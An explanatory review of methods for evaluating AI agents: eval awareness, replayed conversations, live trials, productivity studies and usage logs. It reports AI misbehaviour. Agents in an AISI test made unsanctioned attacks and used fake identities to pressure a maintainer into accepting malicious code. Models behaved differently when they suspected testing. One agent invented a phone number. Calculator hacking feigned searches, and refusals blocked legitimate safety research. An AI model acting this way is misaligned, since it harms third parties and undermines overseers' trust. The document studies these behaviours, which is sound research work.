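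Researchers tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user and the tools' outputs, in a harness that imitated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. For comparison, the researchers summarised tasks from logs of AISI's own staff using Claude Code and ran those tasks again in the simulated environment.

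| Logs | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code | Real | Real |
| The same tasks run again | Real | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated |

The first two kinds of log differ mainly in the environment. When models had to pick which of two such logs came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. Models were much better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real logs, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly concluded that recognition depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is.

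The real logs all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated logs it had produced itself. Given what Li and colleagues found about writing style, this difference could have made the comparison easier or harder for some models.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may do little harm, because the same task would also arouse suspicion in real use. In the formula, a and b would then be equal. The argument is sound if the tasks occur as often in real use as in the test. But models probably don't yet do many of the high-stakes tasks in these scenarios, so no logs exist to check whether this is true.

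None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. A grading model flagged a few runs, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the models could recognise the scenarios as tests, and because Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused the work, which left them little chance to sabotage it. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice outside the tests, when AISI's staff asked for help with their actual research.

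The models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with it. These figures include passing mentions, after which a model often carried on as if the work were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

### What models represent and what they say

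A model may recognise a test even if its output doesn't mention it. Heidari and colleagues studied this in six open-weight models, whose internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) researchers can inspect. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, each pair giving the same task framed once as real use and once as an evaluation. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two framings, then checked whether it could separate real chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

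It could do so in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer, but it did no better than chance at some other layers. The chats and the benchmark also differ in topic, style and length, so the signal may partly reflect what benchmark questions look like.

The models rarely mentioned a test. GPT-5.4 scored 3,000 outputs from each model for signs of awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave a zero to at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead to a mention. Its rank correlation with the scores never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction in the activations would give. But when the researchers strengthened the signal, several models mentioned tests more often.

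How rare these mentions appear depends heavily on the scoring scale. GPT-5.4, instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, gave between 57% and 67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models a score above zero on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 3% to 6% on the original scale. Most of these scores were near the top of the scale, so borderline cases don't fully explain the difference. Heidari and colleagues say that the choice of scale does not change their findings. This is true of the weak link between signal and statement, but the rate of stated awareness remains very uncertain.

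How often models say they are being tested also varies between tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that they said so extremely rarely. Heidari and colleagues report that one leading model mentioned being in a test so often that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of its alignment.

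### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models recognise tests. According to Heidari and colleagues, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to act covertly. The finding came from counterfactual tests, which compare a model's behaviour with and without such reasoning. If it is right, some of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may come from models recognising the tests.

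Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect. According to Heidari and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues compared open-weight models' own outputs on benchmarks and also wrote the beginning of the models' reasoning for them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) also describes the effect as limited.

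The study designs differ enough that both findings could be true. Apollo Research and OpenAI measured covert action, where an agent has an obvious reason to care whether anyone is watching, whereas Knecht and colleagues used benchmarks, where an agent may have less to hide. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Heidari and colleagues cite another study in which stated awareness of being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark.

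The effect of suspecting a test also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks in a model's reasoning that the user is testing its abilities from remarks that the user is testing its limits. The researchers had a model continue its reasoning with such a remark either left in or cut out. Leaving in a remark about limits raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while leaving in one about abilities raised them by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

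These effects are far smaller than the raw association. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it had mentioned a test of its abilities than when it had mentioned a test of its limits. An alarming request plausibly causes both the remark about limits and the refusal. A study that only compared runs with different remarks would greatly overstate the effect of the remarks.

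Cutting a remark about being tested out of a model's reasoning could also understate the effect of recognition, since the model may still suspect a test and often says so again later. This kind of edit measures only the effect of stating the suspicion, and results from Heidari and colleagues suggest that such statements are a poor guide to what a model has recognised. They also describe a study in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test. The finding by Knecht and colleagues is therefore good evidence that stated awareness has little effect on some benchmarks, but not that recognition has little effect in general.

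Kaplan looked for an effect of test recognition without relying on models to say that they recognised a test. Kaplan trained two small models on subtly harmful advice, then measured how far their answers had shifted. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted as much as answers to the others, so the models did not seem to hide the change when a question looked like a test. Larger models may behave differently.

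Less is known about models that misbehave because they suspect a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some misbehaviour to models giving researchers what they seem to want. It also reports that models told they were in real use still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%.

### Tests built from real conversations

Evaluators can avoid many of these cues by starting from real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rate of each was the forecast for the new model.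 After release, the researchers graded a sample of its real replies the same way.

The approach greatly reduced recognition. Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with traditional tests of alignment, using GPT-5.2 to produce the replies and separate copies of it to judge them:

| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | at least 98.9% |
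| Model said it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Model reasoned about oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

On all three measures, the tests built from real conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. They would therefore look like tests at most 14% of the time, which lowers a − b in the formula from about 0.94 to less than 0.09. If an agent's rate of unwanted action were 4 percentage points lower when it suspected a test, the error would shrink from 3.7 points to about 0.3.

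The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and about 1.3 million conversations from four models. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of banned content that OpenAI's usual tests also cover, the forecasts were right in 12 of 13 such cases. The usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

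Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Grouping the behaviours this way makes the forecasts look better in the first group and worse in the second, because assuming no change is bound to be more accurate where rates changed less. Nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall in.

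The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They then ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and compared the replies with its original ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Using real conversations can therefore make a test hard to recognise without making its software match the live product.

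A match between the forecast and the rate measured after release doesn't show that the grader is accurate. The grader could miss the same kinds of deceptive replies before and after release, which would make both figures too low.

All of these forecasts concern single replies in ordinary chats. Agents are harder to test in this way because each action can change files or databases that later steps depend on. Williams and colleagues simulated about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by the company's employees, using a model to write the tools' replies. The model could consult the original log, a copy of the code from that date, past replies from similar tools and read-only network services. With these resources, another model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without them, the figure was 11.6%. The simulated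 runs also had rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real runs by the same model. Forecasting a new model's rates is harder, especially if it comes with tools that don't appear in the old logs.

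## Live trials on real tasks

Replaying real conversations makes a test hard to recognise, but no customer reads the replies and the tools are still simulated. In a live trial, the returns agent would send real refunds to customers. The evaluator would not have to check whether a simulation behaves like the real system, but would lose much of the control and repetition that a benchmark allows.

Evaluators run live trials in three main ways. They can give an agent one long task and study the attempt closely, to see whether the agent can do it at all. They can randomly allow or forbid people to use AI on their own work, to see whether it helps. Or they can run agents many times on live systems, to count how often the agents succeed or do something they shouldn't.

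### One long task, studied closely

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes trials that typically have five features. The setting is live, there are only one or a few tasks, each task would take a person days or weeks, people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs. A trial doesn't need all five. For example, the paper includes a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler inside a sandbox, because it was a single long task that people monitored and assessed in detail.

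They argue that benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate agents' abilities. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so agents can improve at the test without gaining the wider skill. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work, which again makes agents look better than they are. But an agent that could do the work may fail a benchmark task because it hits a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Evaluators also can't afford a large budget for each of hundreds of tasks. And benchmarks report average performance, whereas early warning of a new ability depends on the best an agent can do with ample money and some help.

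Whether a CAPTCHA makes a test too harsh depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator estimating what agents will soon be able to do can reasonably have a person solve it. But for a shop using the returns agent now, getting stuck on a courier's login page is a failure, because the return is still unfinished.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten such trials from February 2025 to March 2026. The C compiler cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux kernel, but at around 100,000 lines of code, fixing one fault began to break other things. An agent playing Pokémon Red got stuck in one part of the game for about 80 hours. Another ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first and later made a weekly profit, but journalists could still manipulate it into giving away stock. Human help sometimes decided the outcome. When researchers asked two agents to train a neural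 network to work as a general-purpose computer, both cheated when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

Almost every report lacked something a reader needs, such as a clear statement of what the trial measured, a record of human help, or public logs. Often the only account came from the people who ran the experiment. Researchers also choose which attempts to publish, so the survey can't show how often agents succeed at such tasks.

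### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues then ran their own trial, the first in a planned series called CRUX. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, to make a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the steps other than coding, such as obtaining signing certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and seeing the app through review.

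In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the policy and submitted everything. Apple's decision took another ten days, and the app is now in the store. Running the model cost about $991. Building and submitting the app used $25 of that, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had decided. The checks cost so much partly because the set-up activated the agent every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Preparing the test took eight hours of human work and about another $50.

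People stepped in five times. The researchers blame the agent for only one intervention, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it. The other four came from a required human approval before release, Apple's block on simulated clicks in security dialogs, and a crash in OpenClaw. In an essay version of the paper, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the researchers report two errors, this one and another that needed no intervention. In the second, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the researchers found out only when they read the logs.

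Even the number of avoidable interventions depends on what counts as the agent. Kapoor and colleagues classify the crash as an infrastructure fault, and acknowledge that this was a judgment call. If the agent is the model and its harness together, the crash was also the agent's failure, and the number rises to two.

A single rescue can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one. Its chance of finishing alone is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If a person fixes one failed step, the agent finishes whenever it fails no more than once:

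0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 91%

When runs that a person rescued count as successes, a failure rate of 40% becomes 9%, although the agent is no better at any step. The lower figure is relevant to a company that will have someone on hand to step in, but it is of little use for predicting how the agent will do unattended.

The app's sound switch did nothing, and the screenshots the agent made for the store had visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication was a lenient test of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no serious objection, the trial also did not show whether the agent could have dealt with a rejection.

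The researchers had told the agent that they were testing it and would count avoidable requests for help. This hardly weakens the published app as evidence of the agent's ability, but it may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for one.

### Research judged by the original authors

Most research has no finish as clear as publishing an app. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked the original authors to review the agent's paper like any other submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

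One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8, again under OpenClaw, had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers patched. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

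The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and prose that was very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

Part of the explanation for the rejections is in the logs. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers available to both agents pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

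Within one project, the agents succeeded at some kinds of work and failed at others. A benchmark that tested only the engineering steps would have made them look ready for this research.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found more realistic data, but it again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The similar result makes OpenClaw a less likely cause of the failures, though the researchers had spent less time preparing the second harness.

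The trial used only two questions, which is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The trial had no human comparison, and a person with the same question and six days might also have written a paper that the reviewers rejected. The result therefore shows that the agents missed the conference's standard, but not that they did worse than people would have.

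Human help is less of a problem here than in the app trial. The researchers gave the agents an extra day (included in the six) and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Such help makes a success harder to interpret, but a failure is more convincing when it happens despite the help.

### Developers with and without AI

An agent that can't finish a project alone may still help someone who can. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running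 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip. This matters because AI can raise counts of finished tasks or lines of code without any more work getting done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues instead compared the time that the tasks took:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The researchers estimated S at +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), meaning that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this.

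The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics specialists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%. A survey of these groups would therefore have got even the direction of the effect wrong. In a later survey of its own, METR (2026) describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that could not otherwise be studied.

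### How a slowdown fits with high benchmark scores

METR (2025) was concerned that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are useless, since it had recently found that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. A benchmark measures how often an agent succeeds, while the trial measured how much time a person saves, which also depends on how fast that person works alone and how long they spend supervising the AI.

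Suppose a developer needs h minutes to do a task alone and spends c minutes instructing the agent and checking its work. If the agent succeeds with probability s, and the developer starts again whenever it fails, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − s) × h

The agent saves time only if its success rate, s, is greater than c/h, the supervision time divided by the time the person would need alone. For example, if an agent succeeds 60% of the time and needs 25 minutes of supervision, a newcomer to the project who needs 60 minutes alone will need 49 minutes on average with the agent, which is 18% less time. An expert who needs 30 minutes alone will need 37 minutes on average with the same agent, which is 23% more.

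METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, while the developers in the trial knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues found a larger slowdown on issues the developers knew better, though they warn against relying on such comparisons between subsets of the data.

The standard for success also differed. If maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests, as METR found on SWE-bench Verified, an agent that scores 60% produces acceptable work only 30% of the time. At that rate, the newcomer would need 67 minutes, 12% longer than working alone. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The researchers also had early evidence that agents running alone could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects but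 left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style.

The rules allowed developers to use AI but didn't require it, so a developer who knew when to avoid it would not have been slowed down. Over-optimism about AI is therefore probably part of the explanation for the slowdown, along with the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size, the unwritten knowledge they require, and the AI's unreliability. Becker and colleagues found some support for each of these factors. They don't claim that the slowdown applies to smaller projects, less experienced developers or newer models.

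METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out a slight slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers now refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. If AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks, all equally long, and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% overall. But if the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial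 will show a saving of only 12.5%. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but can't tell from the trial by how much. This selection problem will grow as the tools improve, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to avoid being randomly assigned to work without it.

### Repeated runs on the live internet

The developers checked the AI's work before it reached anyone else. Agents that act on live systems by themselves can affect people who never agreed to take part, as happened in a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network but could also use the open internet. AISI had switched off developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

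In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases little except human vigilance prevented it.

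The overall rate of unsanctioned actions was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

In September 2026, TNW reported a higher rate from AISI's entirely simulated pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. In more than a quarter of runs, the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, although nobody had asked it to. This test and the live runs used different models and settings. The live figure also covers any unsanctioned action, while the simulated one covers completed attacks. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that simulation exaggerates the danger, or that Astra is about three times as dangerous as the models in the live runs.

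The agents may also have had different beliefs about their situation. AISI can't yet say when the agents in the live runs understood that their actions were real. A paired comparison could measure the effect of simulation, but AISI could hardly justify letting agents attack real people for that purpose.

Live access doesn't make a test representative of ordinary use. The public can't use these models with the filters off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. The runs show the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is elsewhere.

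### How much a clean record shows

An evaluator may run a live trial several times and see no failures at all. If the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The short form works well for 30 trials or more.

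| Clean trials | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim takes roughly 470 trials. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, the claim takes about 375 trials even when the grader records none.

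By this rule, one published app is compatible with an agent that fails 95% of the time. The app proves that success is possible but is almost no evidence of reliability. Repeating the trial 300 times at the same cost per trial would take about $300,000 and put 300 trial apps into Apple's queue. Two failures are also limited evidence, because an agent with a 78% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The case against the research agents therefore rests much more on the mistakes found in the logs and reviews than on the number of rejections.

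For the five models with no unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 7% if all five share the same rate. If each model had its own rate and about nine runs, the limit for each would be about 28%. Both limits assume independent runs, but AISI's were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

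Trials are much easier to repeat when tasks are short. A shop could let the returns agent handle 300 real requests, with an employee approving each refund before it goes out. This would protect customers without hiding failures if the shop recorded what the agent tried to do before the employee corrected it. However, 300 requests would probably include no rare cases, such as an order paid for with two gift cards, so the trial would not show how the agent handles them.

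## Records of deployed use and incidents

The shop's logs for a year might contain dozens of the rare cases that a short trial misses. Companies that develop AI models hold millions of logs from real users and real systems, covering whatever mix of tasks people bring. But nobody wrote a success condition for these tasks in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what the user wanted, whether the agent delivered it and how hard the task was.

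### Estimating success from logs

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used two random samples from one week in November 2025, one of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and one of a million records from its API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. For each conversation or record, a Claude model answered set questions, including whether Claude had completed the task and how long a competent person would have needed alone. The researchers sorted the results by task using O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, then plotted each task's success rate against the estimated time a person would need.

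| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at 50% success | 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

Appel and colleagues found that success on the API fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, reaching 50% at 3.5 hours. They compare the 3.5 hours with METR's horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the sample period.

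The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Appel and colleagues fitted a straight line. If that line passes through the overall averages, success drops by about one percentage point per hour, from 69% at one hour to 65% at five. A curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through those two values, would not reach 50% until more than 800 hours. The logs therefore show that success on Claude.ai declines slowly over the observed range, but provide very little evidence of where it reaches 50%.

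The fitted line for API success rates is above 50% for any task shorter than 3.5 hours, yet the average request takes 1.7 hours and only 49% of requests succeed. This is probably because the line averages over kinds of task, so a common task with a low success rate affects it less than it affects the overall rate.

Claude grades each record from the log alone. An API record contains one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so it doesn't show whether the code in the reply later failed. For privacy reasons, the researchers could compare Claude's grades with a person's only on a small set of Claude.ai conversations in which users had sent feedback. To check the API grades, they used internal and synthetic data. They describe the measures as right in direction but not exact. Grading errors in both directions would also flatten the curve, as they did in the returns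 agent's benchmark.

### How users shape the curve

METR gives every agent the same tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to give an agent. Appel and colleagues point out that if users avoid tasks they expect the agent to fail, the success rate in the logs will be higher than the rate across all the tasks they could have given it.

This selection can also change the slope. Suppose half the tasks at every length are routine and half are unusual. Users give agents every one-hour task, because they lose little if the agent fails. At four hours they hand over all the routine tasks but only a third of the unusual ones, and at 16 hours only the routine ones.

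| Task length | Success on routine tasks | Success on unusual tasks | Success on all tasks | Success in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 60% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

A benchmark with an equal mix would give a 50% horizon of four hours, while the logs would give about 51 hours for the same agent, with every grade correct in both. Success in the logs never drops below 60%, so the 51-hour figure comes from extending a straight line fitted against the logarithm of task length.

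Abandoned attempts can raise the measured success rate further. Suppose users bring 100 four-hour tasks, of which 65 succeed and 35 fail, and in 15 of the failures the user closes the window without reporting a problem. If the grader leaves out those 15 because the outcome is unclear, the measured rate is 65 out of 85, or 76%. If it counts them as successes because the agent's last message was confident, the rate is 80%.

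Users also split long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Appel and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the slow decline on Claude.ai, where users can steer the work at each turn. When all the steps take place in one conversation, the log records a success on a long task, even though the agent may never have worked alone for more than a few minutes. If the user starts a new conversation for each step, the log contains only successes on short tasks.

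The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). One turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to about 45 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, because a turn is the time the agent itself runs before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

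Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits partly limited their length. Within Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is reasonable evidence that people can safely intervene somewhat less, but it doesn't show how much less. To find out, Anthropic would have to let agents continue on tasks where users now intervene, and count the failures.

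Deployment records also depend on how experienced the user is. Claude Code users with little experience interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9% but more often let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced Claude.ai users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. A success rate from logs could therefore rise because users have learned to work with the agent, even if the agent hasn't changed.

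Results in usage logs could stay flat while the agent improves. Appel and colleagues note that users may respond to a better model by giving it harder versions of the same tasks. Logs from two periods can't separate the model's improvement from the change in difficulty unless someone also runs both models on a fixed set of tasks.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Anthropic's logs suggest horizons at least as long as METR's, while logs from inside OpenAI seem to suggest shorter ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an agent to classify whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

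In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these results with benchmarks. He reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. OpenAI's text gives no 80% horizon, but Naam estimates from the chart that it is roughly 15 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, about 12 times as long.

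Much of the difference from Anthropic's results comes from how each company treats human help. Appel and colleagues count a conversation as a success however often the user stepped in, whereas Naam counts only unassisted successes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September that more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band "required at least one intervention". On its page, OpenAI confirms the proportion for the previous six months but writes that the tasks "involved" one or more interventions. Leaving out assisted successes therefore cuts the success rate for these tasks by more than half.

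People also step in when the agent would have succeeded alone, so a person can be involved in a task without their help being required. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But 7% of interruptions came from users who had enough help to carry on, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. If OpenAI's researchers behave similarly, unassisted success understates what the agents could have done alone, while total success overstates it.

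The required success rate explains more of the difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives unassisted success rates for two bands of task length:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough check of Naam's figure. Placing each rate at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's type of curve through them gives these horizons:

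| Horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% values lie far outside the two bands, so they could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's reading of the earlier chart. They also show how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam sees very little, since the 50% horizon more than doubled and the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents got much better at long tasks, but on this curve they still failed a fifth of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes.

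In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising its success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates about nine minutes from a similar chart by Google. He argues that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Those ratios go beyond what anyone has measured. METR has published no horizons for the newest models, so the benchmark figure in each ratio is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. The two figures in each ratio also rest on different definitions of task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR counts as three hours could take such an expert 18 minutes. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows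 the code, a tenfold difference in speed could explain nearly the whole gap between its agents and Mythos Preview, though ten is the upper end of the range.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended in a real company. But his comparison, which he says isn't like for like, doesn't show how much of the gap comes from messier work and how much from different definitions of length, help and success. OpenAI's September figures also leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often in those sessions, the true success rates are even lower.

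Changes in which tasks researchers delegate may also explain part of the rise between March and October, OpenAI warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The agents' unassisted success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August, though OpenAI measured this growth in tokens, not in numbers of tasks.

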